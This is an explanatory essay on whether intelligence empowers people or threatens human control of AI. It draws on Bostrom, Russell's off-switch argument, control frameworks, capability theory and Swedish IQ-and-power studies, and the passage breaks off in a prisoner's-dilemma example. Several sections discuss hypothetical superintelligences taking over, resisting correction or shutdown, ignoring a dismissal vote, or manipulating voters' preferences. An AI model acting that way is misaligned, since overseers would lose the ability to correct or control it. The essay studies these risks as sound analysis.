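# Intelligence, human empowerment and the controllability of advanced AI

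## What do intelligence, power and control mean in this debate?

People have long disagreed about whether greater intelligence, in humans or machines, gives humanity more power over its future. Some see intelligence as the source of human power, since people farm, cure diseases and run governments by learning, reasoning and planning. They expect more intelligence to empower people further. Others think a machine more intelligent than people would escape human control, so building one would take power away from people.

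Both views go back to the first decades of computing. In a talk of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Historians still disagree about how much irony he intended. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, opens by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first ultraintelligent machine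 would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote this conclusion usually drop the proviso, according to Gizmodo. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made control a central subject of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that a superintelligent machine would be hard to control and might take over the world to accomplish its goals. He called the task of preventing this the control problem.

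Good expressed both the hopeful view and the fearful view in the same paper without contradicting himself. The hopeful view is about intelligence that serves people's own goals, while the fearful view is about intelligence in a machine whose goals may differ from theirs. "Power" also means the ability to do things in the hopeful view, but the ability to make others do things in the fearful one.

### Intelligence and where it sits

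In this debate, intelligence means the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of situation by learning, reasoning and planning. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell traces this idea to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. Later thinkers added uncertainty and a measure of value, and came to define a rational action as the one with the best expected outcome for the person who takes it. The founders of AI research applied the same idea to machines. In what Russell calls the standard model, people give a machine an objective, and the machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve it.

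This definition does not restrict what the goal may be, so a system could be extremely good at reaching an objective that no human cares about. The definition also does not require a system to be conscious or to think like a human.

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The standard is the best human performance, and a chess program that beats every grandmaster falls well short because it excels in only one domain. A smaller difference in ability can still matter. The capability gap, the difference in ability between an AI system and the people who oversee it, can be wide in one field long before any system is superintelligent.

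There are three ways to add intelligence to a person's affairs, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one. Cognitive enhancement raises the person's own mental ability, for instance with a drug, embryo selection or a brain implant. An intelligent tool gives the person something to consult without changing their own ability. An agent acts in the person's place. Suppose a woman wants to contest a tax bill. With a better memory and quicker reasoning, she reads the tax code and builds the argument herself. With a tool, she asks which rules apply, judges the answer and decides what to file. With an agent, she says "deal with this", and the agent picks the argument, writes to the tax office and accepts a settlement.

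Her bill may fall by the same amount in each case, but what she can do afterwards differs. If she was enhanced, she can contest next year's bill too, and if she used a tool, she can do so for as long as she has it. If she used an agent, she has delegated the smaller choices within the task, such as whether to settle quickly or hold out on a point of principle, and she may never learn that there was a choice. In practice, the line between tool and agent is blurred, since the same AI model can answer a question or, with permission to send messages and make payments, carry out the whole errand.

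Russell's main criticism of the standard model is that it applies to machines a definition of intelligence suited to people, which is success in pursuing one's own objectives. He argues that the definition suits people because they are entitled to pursue their own objectives, while machines are not. More intelligence helps a person achieve their own goals, but it helps a machine with a fixed objective achieve that objective, which benefits people only if someone specified it correctly. Russell thinks people can seldom do so outside artificial settings such as board games.

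### Power-to and power-over

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "power". Power-to is an agent's capacity to carry out a broad range of actions and reach its goals. Power-over is its capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not do.

Someone can have power over you without disempowering you. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales borrows an example from Amy Allen, a theorist of power. An honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players do things they would not otherwise do, so the coach has power over them. But they consent to it, and the coach uses it to sharpen their skills, help them bond and further their careers. Most people would not say that the coach disempowers the team. Bales uses the term "domination" for power over others that is illegitimate.

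Bales uses this distinction to rebut the argument that AI systems will gain power, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that humans will therefore lose power. The second premise is true of domination, which requires someone to be dominated, but false of power-to. If a researcher develops a cure for cancer, the researcher can do more with the resulting wealth, and the patients can do more because they are healthier. The reasons for expecting AI systems to gain power mostly concern power-to, so it does not follow that humans will lose power.

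So the hopeful and the fearful view can both be true. A medical AI that finds a cure increases the power-to of millions of people. An equally intelligent system that runs a country's weapons and payment networks could hold power over them. One system might do both. Bales's argument rebuts one bad reason for expecting human disempowerment, but better reasons remain, and he acknowledges the argument's limits. Where land, energy or money is scarce, one party can increase its power-to by taking what another needs. Even power-to that takes nothing from anyone when it is acquired can change the world for the worse when it is used.

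In the coach example, the team can usually withdraw its consent by leaving or by getting the coach replaced, but this may not carry over to machines. Whether people could live under the guidance of a far more intelligent system, as players do under a coach's, depends a good deal on whether they could still withdraw their consent.

If intelligence were defined only as the ability to achieve goals, and power-to as the capacity to achieve them, "more intelligence brings more power" would seem true by definition and need no evidence. The definition of intelligence avoids this by adding the words "by learning, reasoning and planning", which make intelligence one contributor to what a person can do, alongside money, health, allies, legal rights and position. A brilliant prisoner, for example, can have far less power-to than a dull heir. How much intelligence contributes is then an empirical question,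 and the answer could differ between people and machines.

### Control as setting and getting goals

"Control" is the least settled of the terms. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even long discussions of losing control to AI rarely establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to happen anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do. Someone who wins a lottery without cheating had no control over winning, because no honest method wins lotteries reliably.

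The framework separates the entity, which sets goals, from the system, which is whatever the entity uses to reach them. An entity can be a person, a company, a nation or something as loose as the field of mathematics. To be in control, it needs four things:

- **Goal setting.** The entity must be able to set goals continually, and to replace them when they fail or stop serving it.
- **A working control loop.** Its system must sense what is happening, decide on a response and act, then sense again.
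- **Enough variety of response.** The system needs the capacity to counteract whatever disturbances its surroundings produce, a condition known in cybernetics as the law of requisite variety.
- **Aligned subsystems.** Where parts of the system pursue goals of their own, those goals must serve the goals of the whole.

Chin and colleagues return several times to the example of a delivery company. When bad weather closes a road, the company must be able to change its plan, so it needs to know where its parcels are and have other means of transport. It also depends on its drivers. If it pays a bonus for parcels scanned at the right address, a dishonest driver can scan each parcel on the doorstep and then keep it, and the company's figures will still look good.

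Someone can control a system without commanding every part of it. A company leaves the steering to the driver, and a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. Delegating like this usually involves a trade-off between variety and alignment. A driver with wide discretion can cope with more surprises but also has more opportunities to work against the company, and strict rules reduce both. The same trade-off applies to an AI agent, which is useful largely because it is free to handle situations that nobody foresaw.

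*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" more narrowly, for operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent failures, such as a built-in limit that blocks a forbidden action. It distinguishes control from oversight, which works through policy and governance or reviews what has already happened, as in an audit of last month's decisions. This usage suits an engineer or regulator who has to document how people supervise a particular system. Control *of an AI* in this sense is one means to control in the broader sense of Chin and colleagues.

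The broad definition also has a weakness. Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to context and to whoever sets the goals. If machines took over everything ambitious and a population gradually asked for less, it might go on setting modest goals and meeting them, and the definition would count it as largely in control. The framework partly addresses this by treating the loss of the ability to set goals in some domain as a partial loss of control. But a person can remain formally able to set a goal after it has stopped being attainable, and then sensibly drop it. Detecting that kind of loss requires looking at the range of things people could do as well as their success in what they attempt, as the capability approach in philosophy and economics does.

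### Losing control of an AI, and losing what people care about

Most discussions of "AI loss of control" are about failing to constrain the AI itself. Chin and colleagues separate this from losing control of the things people care about, such as friendships, a reliable food supply or courts that can establish facts. People could lose either kind of control without losing the other.

In one of their cases, an Air Canada chatbot gave discounts that company policy did not allow. The airline had lost control of what its software promised, but its larger goals were hardly in danger. The reverse can happen when people flood the courts with fake evidence made by AI. Each AI tool may do exactly what its user asked, and no machine gains control, yet the courts become less able to do their work. Russell's social media example is similar. He argues that algorithms built to maximise clicks learn to change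 their users so that the users click more predictably. A company could switch off such an algorithm at any time, but if he is right about the mechanism, it harms users' ability to form their own goals. Russell says only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation.

Whether a small loss becomes a large one depends on the circumstances. Chin and colleagues give the example of the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments but sank with five. Even then, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have saved the passengers. For AI, the corresponding questions are how much depends on the system, what could replace it, and whether people could repair the damage in time. A superintelligence with goals opposed to human goals would be a special case, because it could work against the repair.

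Alignment and corrigibility affect these two losses differently. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want or would endorse, and it mainly affects whether people get what they care about. In the framework of Chin and colleagues, it belongs to the fourth requirement whenever an AI system is part of people's means of pursuing their goals. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it, change its goals or shut it down, and it mainly affects whether they keep control of the AI. A corrigible system with the wrong goal does harm until somebody notices and stops it. A system with the right goal that refuses correction may produce excellent results for years, but by the first requirement its users have already lost some control, because they can't redirect it if they change their minds.

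The two properties overlap, since people who value being able to change their minds would be unlikely to endorse a system that prevented it. Russell's proposed replacement for the standard model tries to derive one from the other. His machine's sole objective is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what those are and learns about them from human behaviour. A person reaching for the off switch is evidence that the machine was about to do something the person does not want. Letting the person press it then serves the machine's objective, or at least does not set it back. This incentive to allow shutdown comes from the machine's uncertainty, so a machine that was sure of its objective would not have it.

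## How do philosophers and economists define empowerment?

Broadly, empowerment is a gain in what people can do, including their power to choose their own goals. Philosophers and economists have defined it more precisely in four ways. Standard economics focuses on what people can afford, while the capability approach focuses on what they can do and be. Development economists measure whether people who once lacked important choices now make them. Republican political philosophers ask whether anyone holds unchecked power over a person.

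The four accounts often agree. A poor farmer who learns to read, earns more and wins the right to vote is more empowered by all of them. The accounts disagree when people become wealthier and healthier but lose their say in decisions.

Suppose a benevolent superintelligence has made everyone rich and healthy. People choose their own homes, friends, work and pastimes, but the superintelligence makes all the large decisions, such as what the laws should be, how to use land and energy, and which technologies to develop. It decides well and treats everyone kindly. Has it empowered them?

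### What people can afford

Standard economics starts from the budget set. If a person has income m, and two goods have prices p₁ and p₂, the set contains every pair of quantities x₁ and x₂ for which p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ ≤ m. If the person's income doubles while prices stay the same, they can buy everything they could before and much more. A larger income at the same prices is therefore a gain in power-to, and it is fairly easy to measure.

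The theory of revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, offers a way to learn what people value without asking them. If a woman buys a radio when she could have afforded a coat instead, she reveals that she prefers the radio. This approach respects people's own judgement, since no official has to decide what is good for them.

It has a weakness that matters for the example. Economists usually value a set of options by the best option in it, meaning the one the person would pick. Suppose a shop stocks thirty kinds of bread and a man always buys rye. If the shop drops the other twenty-nine, he has lost nothing by this measure. That seems harmless with bread, but it implies that a ruler who always gave people what they would have picked could take away every alternative at no cost to them. (Formal empowerment, a measure from AI research, does give weight to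 unused options, because it depends on the range of outcomes an agent's actions could bring about.)

Income can also be a misleading measure of who has choice. In *Agency, Well-Being and Inequality*, the development scholar Naila Kabeer writes that income measures of poverty assume that people with little income have little choice, and that this lack of choice is reflected in lower well-being. She argues that gender disrupts this relationship, so the measures capture women's poverty badly. For instance, a wife in a prosperous household may have no say over any of its money.

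In the benevolent ruler's world, household budgets have grown enormously, and on the standard account people have gained more than any policy has ever given them. This account leaves out their loss of influence over laws and the direction of technology, because they never bought that influence with household income. The theory allows an economist to include political influence among the things people value and ask how much income they would give up to keep it. But income statistics would not reveal the answer, and people's choices would reveal it only if they were offered the chance to buy their influence back.

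### What people can do and be

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed the capability approach from the late 1970s, partly in response to problems like these. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he shifted attention from goods to "functionings", the things a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished, reading or appearing in public without shame. A person's capability is the set of combinations of functionings they could achieve. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but the one who fasts could have eaten. Valuing only the chosen option would miss this difference in capability, because their functioning is the same.

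Sen's followers use the term conversion factors for the conditions that affect whether a person can turn goods into functionings. A bicycle gives a woman mobility only if she is physically able to ride it, the roads are passable and custom lets women cycle. More formally, let X be the set of bundles of goods a person can obtain, and F the set of ways they can turn goods into functionings. Their capability set is every result f(x) that they can reach with some x in X and some f in F. Higher income enlarges X. A ramp, a change in the law or better health enlarges F, so a person can gain capability without earning more. A disabled person may need more income than others to reach the same capability.

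Capabilities are hard to observe because they include what people could have done but did not. Khan (2013), in *Development as Freedom*, calls the Human Development Index, which the UN promotes, the most notable attempt to apply the idea to data. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per head, which are mostly achievements and means rather than capabilities. Such simplifications can displace the original idea. The economist Sabina Alkire found that early World Bank documents on poverty reduction used "capabilities" to mean health and education. "Freedom had vanished," she writes. The benevolent ruler could raise every country to the top of the index while leaving its citizens no say in public decisions.

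Sen's own theory would account for this, because he separates a person's well-being from their agency, which is their ability to act on behalf of what they value and have reason to value. The two can conflict. A nurse who volunteers for an epidemic ward exercises her agency for the sake of something she values, but probably lowers her own well-being. Sen holds that agency is valuable in itself and also helps reduce poverty. In the ruler's world, people have far more freedom to live well and far more agency in private life, but almost no agency over their shared future.

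Another of Sen's distinctions complicates that verdict. In lectures he published in 1985, he distinguished procedural control, which people have if they make the decisions themselves, from effective power, which they have if things go as they would choose. An author whose proofreader corrects errors exactly as the author would wish has effective power over the text without procedural control. Similarly, if the machine made each large decision exactly as people would have, they might lose only procedural control. But a ruler that follows its own view of what is good for people gives them neither. People also often find out what they want from their society by arguing and deciding. If they have stopped doing so, there may no longer be a collective choice for the machine to anticipate.

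The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, the other main author of the approach, gives a firmer answer. She lists central capabilities that every person should have to at least some threshold, and she holds that more of one cannot make up for the lack of another. Her list includes the ability to take part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. The ruler has removed that ability, and on her account wealth cannot make up for the loss.

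Even if the ruler's subjects were content, that would not settle whether they had lost anything, because people can stop wanting what they cannot have. Nussbaum is also known for her work on this tendency, called adaptive preferences. Her chapter on the subject in *Women and Human Development* opens with a woman's account of a doctor's visit to the women's quarters of a house, which were dirty. The woman says the doctor was right to be upset but wrong to think that the women suffered constantly from the neglect, because neglect does not seem unjust to people with low self-regard.

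### Measuring who gets to choose

Development economists needed a definition of empowerment they could measure in the field. The most influential, from Kabeer's *Resources, Agency, Achievements* (1999), is the process by which people who have been denied the ability to make strategic life choices acquire it. This ability has three linked dimensions. Resources are material, human and social, and include future claims as well as present access. Agency covers decision-making and less visible actions, and IFPRI's *WEAI Glossary* (2025) lists negotiation and deception among the latter. Achievements are the resulting well-being. For example, a widow might inherit a field (a resource), farm it against her brother-in-law's wishes (agency) and feed her children from the harvest (an achievement).

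*Gender equality and women's empowerment* (Kabeer, 2005) equates being disempowered with being denied choice. On this definition, empowerment is the change from being denied choice to having it. A billionaire's son may have great power, but he has not been empowered, because he was never denied choice.

The definition also needs some account of which choices matter. Kabeer (2012), in *Empowerment, Citizenship and Gender Justice*, adds several qualifications:

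- **Alternatives.** The person must have been able to choose otherwise, at a bearable cost, and to conceive of doing so. Some norms are so familiar that people cannot imagine questioning them.
- **Importance.** Everyday choices count for less than strategic ones, which shape the direction and quality of a life.
- **Effect on inequality.** A choice that reproduces the chooser's own inferior status, or weakens other people's capacity to choose, does not fit most feminist ideas of empowerment, however actively the person makes it.

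The first and last of these are controversial because they let an outsider overrule what someone says about her own life. Kabeer discusses research by Usha Menon on upper-caste Hindu women in Orissa, in eastern India, who keep to the family compound and regard their seclusion as a mark of superiority. Menon concludes that feminist demands for individual rights do not appeal to these women. Kabeer objects that this treats a culture as uniform and ignores the possibility that a woman might feel oppressed but stay silent. The objection seems right, though it does not show that any woman in the study was silently unhappy.

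The World Bank's scheme focuses on obstacles more than motives. Alsop and Heinsohn (2005), in *Measuring Empowerment in Practice*, define empowerment as a person's or group's capacity to make choices and turn them into the actions and outcomes they want. This capacity depends on agency and opportunity structure. Agency is the ability to envisage options and choose among them, and researchers estimate it from a person's assets, which include savings, literacy, information, self-confidence and membership of organisations. Opportunity structure is the laws, regulations and customs within which the person acts.

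One of their cases is an Indian farmer who wanted a bank loan for an irrigation system. His choice was well informed and made economic sense, but he could not read, and the bank required him to complete 20 forms, pledge all his land and get a lawyer to verify his title to it. He got the loan only after overcoming both his illiteracy and the procedural obstacles, and his household's income then rose. In Benin, a woman who wanted to send her daughters to school faced no legal barrier, but her husband thought it a poor investment and the school staff thought girls' education a waste of time. Changing the law would not have helped her. Legal change has also sometimes achieved little in India, where constitutional amendments of 1992 reserved seats for women representatives, but in many places norms about how women should behave in public have kept them from acting as political leaders.

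Alsop and Heinsohn measure the degree of empowerment by asking whether a person has an opportunity to choose, whether they use it, and whether the choice brings the result they wanted. For the mother in Benin, the questions are whether there is a school, whether she decides to send her daughter, and whether the daughter attends. Researchers can use surveys to ask such questions separately for the state, the market and society.

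Turning the answers into a score requires some arbitrary decisions. The index documented in the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) glossary has ten indicators, and anyone who is adequate in only five counts as disempowered. There is also little proof that empowerment, measured directly, leads to better development outcomes. Alsop and Heinsohn called that link a hypothesis in 2005, because most of the available data covered assets and institutions and hardly any covered the choices themselves.

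By these measures, the benevolent ruler's subjects are empowered in some ways but not in others. A woman who was too poor to leave a violent husband, and now can, has gained the kind of strategic life choice that Kabeer means, even though a machine gave her the money. In Alsop and Heinsohn's terms, her assets and her opportunities in the market have grown greatly. In the domain of the state, however, no one passes their first question, which is whether an opportunity to choose exists. Kabeer would also resist counting the general prosperity as empowerment, because it gives the subjects no choice that would challenge the ruler's power. BroadAgenda, a publication of the University of Canberra, reports a talk in which she called better living standards and well-being good things that are "not necessarily about challenging power".

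### Freedom as having no master

The republican account focuses on that last fact. In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the agent can choose it at will, without having to be guided by what those affected judge to be their interests.

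Under this definition, a master who never interferes still dominates. Pettit compares the master's subject to a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes but keeps hold of the bridle. A law can interfere with citizens without dominating them, provided they can contest it effectively. On a common rival view, negative liberty, people are free so long as nobody actually prevents them from doing what they want. By that standard, the ruler's subjects are free throughout their private lives.

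Pettit also offers an informal "eyeball test" of freedom. Free citizens can look one another in the eye because none of them has reason to flatter or fear the others.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies these ideas to superintelligence. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if people are lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Much work on AI safety tries to ensure that a superintelligence would be friendly. Sparrow replies that "the pets of kind owners are still pets", and considers how a friendly machine might avoid this objection.

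A superintelligence that interfered only to serve people's interests would still be like a benevolent dictator, whose subjects depend on the dictator's goodwill. Sparrow grants that it would help if the machine consulted people and carried out their wishes, as an executive serves a legislature, and that AI can often serve as a tool for people's own goals. But power is compatible with freedom only if those subject to it can also stop it when its justifications fail to convince them. Citizens' ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a machine could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Even if engineers could guarantee that the machine would never want to harm anyone, Sparrow would find this insufficient, because it could still harm people if it wanted to. Freedom would require that it be unable to harm them,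 presumably because its design ruled out wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and points out that fixing its motives would make matters worse if its idea of human interests turned out to be wrong.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously has strong reason to halt the research that might produce it. He allows that in some circumstances people might be right to agree to become a machine's pets, but he thinks they should see becoming pets as a threat.

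Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but questions whether that is so bad. He observes that Sparrow's argument also applies to God, whom people could neither control nor overthrow, so anyone persuaded by it should also hope that God does not exist. Many people would rather reject a premise than accept this conclusion, and Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be as free as possible. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that plans to strike first at any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. A machine that could overrule humanity would prevent the attack, while one unable to act against human interests would allow it. Luck thinks the future in which the attack is prevented is clearly better. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much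 freedom as is compatible with someone being able to step in for the right reasons, just as parents should be able to overrule their children.

This shows that freedom from domination is not the only thing worth wanting, which Sparrow can accept. But it offers less support for the benevolent ruler in the example, who makes every major decision rather than stepping in only when there is an atrocity. The comparison with parents is also weaker than it looks, because parents normally prepare children to govern themselves. Luck himself says he is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

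### If people could take the power back

Another reply is that a machine ruler need not dominate people. Suppose people endorse the arrangement and vote every five years on whether the machine should continue, and it hands the decisions back if they vote no. On Pettit's definition, power that people can effectively contest is not arbitrary, so they would be no more dominated than clients who can dismiss their fund manager.

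Endorsement alone is not enough to support this reply, because people may come to prefer what their constraints allow (adaptive preferences). Kabeer draws on a better test from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who asks whether the people constrained by an arrangement could have refused or renegotiated it. O'Neill adds that unjust arrangements often weaken people's capacity to dissent, so their failure to protest proves little. The reply therefore depends on whether people actually have the power to revoke the arrangement.

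A vote to dismiss the machine could fail to give people real control in more than one way. The machine might be able to ignore the vote, and Sparrow's objection would then apply again, because people would keep their right of dismissal only as long as the machine allowed it. Or the machine might step down willingly after two generations in which nobody had run a court or a power grid. People could then revoke the arrangement only by accepting hardship that no one would choose. A vote would give real control if it worked whether or not the machine agreed, and if people stayed able to manage without the machine.

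Sparrow's standard may be too strict, though. In most countries the army could overthrow the government if enough soldiers wanted to, and it holds back partly because they do not want to. Few people would conclude that the citizens of all these countries are unfree. A republican can answer that no single will decides whether a coup happens, because soldiers are numerous, need one another's cooperation and have to reckon with resistance from everyone else. A lone superintelligence that outmatched all of humanity would face no such check. But Pettit holds that domination comes in degrees, as Luck notes, and a right of dismissal that a machine was very likely to respect would still leave people less dominated than no such right.

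### Three kinds of disempowerment

These accounts also help to separate the different losses people fear from AI. Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment in asking whether AI systems that gained power would disempower humanity.

Pettit is concerned with domination, which is being subject to another's illegitimate power. Bales agrees that sufficiently capable AI systems in charge of armies and economies would plausibly dominate people even if they never used that power. He focuses on active domination because he thinks it is the less settled question.

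Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives day to day, for instance by obtaining food and shelter or forming relationships. The capability approach fits this kind of loss most closely. The standard economic account covers part of it, since people who lose land or income can afford less, but leaves out any loss of friendship or meaning that doesn't affect their budgets.

Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. None of the four accounts was designed to describe this, because they mostly cover what individuals or groups can do within a society that people run. The closest concepts are Sen's idea of agency, Nussbaum's political capability and the state domain in Alsop and Heinsohn's scheme. They match only loosely because Bales applies the term to humanity as a whole. If one human dictator controlled the whole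 world using obedient machines, humanity would not be disenfranchised in his sense, though nearly every person alive would have lost their influence.

The benevolent ruler disenfranchises humanity almost completely, though it does not incapacitate anyone. Unless people can really dismiss it, it also dominates them, at least in Pettit's sense. A subtler ruler might leave every election in place but shape what voters want. Bales would not call that disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. Researchers could not detect it from income figures, health statistics, or a survey that covered only whether people had voted and got the result they wanted. They would have to ask, as Kabeer does, whether people could still conceive of choosing differently.

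## Are more intelligent people and societies more powerful?

More intelligent people have more power on average, but many very intelligent people have little. The correlation looks stronger for groups, though researchers disagree about how much of it is causal. Humanity probably could not have become powerful without its intelligence, but it gained most of its power long after human brains reached their present size.

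Researchers must measure intelligence separately from power to test whether more intelligent people are more powerful. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that if intelligence meant only success in achieving goals, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Most studies avoid this problem by using a written test of reasoning, such as an IQ test. These tests leave out much of what people need to pursue a goal over several years, but they don't count power as intelligence.

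### Politicians, chief executives and top earners

Much of the best evidence on individuals comes from Sweden. For decades, nearly every Swedish man took a test of verbal, spatial, technical and general reasoning at about 18, as part of a two-day military assessment. Good results led to better postings, so the men had a reason to try. Sweden also keeps linked records on its citizens, so researchers can compare a man's score with the position he held decades later. Since the test came first, holding power cannot have raised the score. The studies report differences in standard deviations, each equal to 15 IQ points. A man one standard deviation above the average outscores about 84% of other men.

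*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to records of candidates for municipal councils and the national parliament from 1982 to 2010. Average ability rose with rank. Candidates who won council seats scored higher than those who lost, mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament scored 0.84 above. The average MP would outscore about 80% of Swedish men.

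Family privilege does not fully explain why elected politicians have higher cognitive scores than the population as a whole. If it did, politicians would score no better than their siblings, but the gap between politicians and their siblings was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the whole population. Councillors' fathers also had incomes very close to those of the population at large.

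But power did not always go to the most able. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, Swedes commonly see a mayor as more influential than an ordinary MP, because municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP, yet MPs had higher cognitive scores. Doctors scored higher than any group of politicians, followed by academic economists and political scientists. The academics had some of the lowest leadership scores, while mayors were about 0.7 standard deviations above average. Military psychologists rated leadership in an interview, looking for traits such as social maturity and emotional stability.

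The study's main weakness is that it covers only one stable democracy, where parties rank the candidates on their lists, and only men took the tests. It also can't show why able men rise. Parties may want competent people, or able men may be keener to stand.

Chief executives show a similar pattern. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the scores of 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran companies between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% in non-cognitive ability (the psychologists' rating), and was taller than 74%. The researchers estimated that non-cognitive ability had 58% of the weight in predicting who became a chief executive, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%.

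They conclude that good traits appear "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top. The claim that these traits are not sufficient is well supported. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive, and many were lower-level managers, so a lack of interest in business cannot explain why they did not rise further. "Necessary" is too strong if it means that each executive needed high cognitive ability, because 31% of large-company chief executives scored six or lower on the military's nine-point scale, as did 75% of all men.

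Family firms offer another route to power. Founders and heirs who ran such firms had cognitive scores about half a standard deviation below those of chief executives in non-family companies. Heirs had the advantage of being born into the family, and Adams and colleagues suggest that they may also have made up for their lower scores with connections and early experience of business.

Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as men outside the high-skill professions, but the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of this premium. The traits were measured at age 18, so they leave out everything the men learned about running a company afterwards.

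Patel suspects that extreme power is even less correlated with abstract reasoning than with height. The Swedish data suggest otherwise for business, where cognitive ability had more than twice the weight of height. But Patel had rulers such as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in mind, and Swedish executives may be a poor guide to them. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, and it gives him authority. This explanation also fits the heirs. Intelligence can help someone win authority, but so can money, charm or a surname, and people with authority can hire intelligent people.

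### Does ability stop mattering at the top?

High income gives people more power-to. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) suggests that above a certain income, intelligence makes no difference to earnings. This well-known study compared the test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their wages. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in income.

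The study attributes the plateau to family resources and luck. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes the 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu that the study draws on. In the model, each success makes the next one more likely, as when a lucky first job leads to better ones. Highly skilled people gain little from this because they would mostly succeed anyway. Moderately skilled people gain more, and there are many more of them, so they end up outnumbering the highly skilled at the top.

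Ability could still have a large effect on success if this explanation is right. Suppose that 10 men of exceptional ability each have a 30% chance of reaching the top, and 1,000 men of good ability each have a 1% chance. On average, 3 exceptional men and 10 good ones will get there. Most people at the top will be merely good, even though exceptional ability made a man 30 times as likely to succeed. The average ability of top earners is therefore a poor guide to how much a person would gain from being more able.

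It is also unclear how general the plateau is. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, looked for it among Finnish conscripts, using earnings at the same ages. His strictest sample had 336,000 men. The Finnish results resembled the Swedish ones for the lower 90% of earners. Above that, average ability in Finland rose more and more steeply with earnings, and 29% of men in the top 1% of earners had the highest possible test score. He called the reason for the difference a mystery. A later study by Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found no plateau in Norway either. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the study covered over 350,000 men in each country, and the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation above median earners.

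The Swedish sample was much smaller, with only about 590 men in its top 1%. Fortune (2023) reported that it also left out women and immigrants and did not measure motivation or social skills. The larger samples from two similar countries make it risky to conclude that earnings stop rising with intelligence above some level. But like the Swedish studies, they show that ability and success are only loosely connected for any one person. According to Terviö, a Finnish man at the 10th percentile of earnings whose cognitive score beats three-quarters of the men who earn what he does would also score slightly above the median among men at the 80th percentile of earnings.

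### Intelligence in groups

A person's intelligence often benefits other people more than its owner. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. But Britain had many people like him, and Patel argues that this helped it build an empire. He takes the general point from the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ is only modestly correlated with individual income but strongly correlated with how well nations do. On this view, more intelligent societies save more and cooperate better, which lets them build things that no individual could. The national IQ figures are weak evidence because some countries' figures come from small, unrepresentative samples. The claim about cooperation is easier to test because researchers can put people into groups and observe them.

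In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos gave volunteers a test of abstract reasoning, sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups that were otherwise similar, and had each group's members play games with one another for money. The most revealing game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more in any single round by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if both defect.

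The prospect of further rounds makes cooperation worthwhile. For illustration, suppose that both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while someone who defects against a cooperator gets 5. After each round, the game continues with probability δ. Two players who always cooperate can each expect 3/(1 − δ) points in total. A player who always defects, and whose partner stops cooperating after the first round, can expect 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating yields at least as many points as defecting when δ is ½ or more. Working this out, or learning it from experience, requires weighing an immediate gain against later losses.

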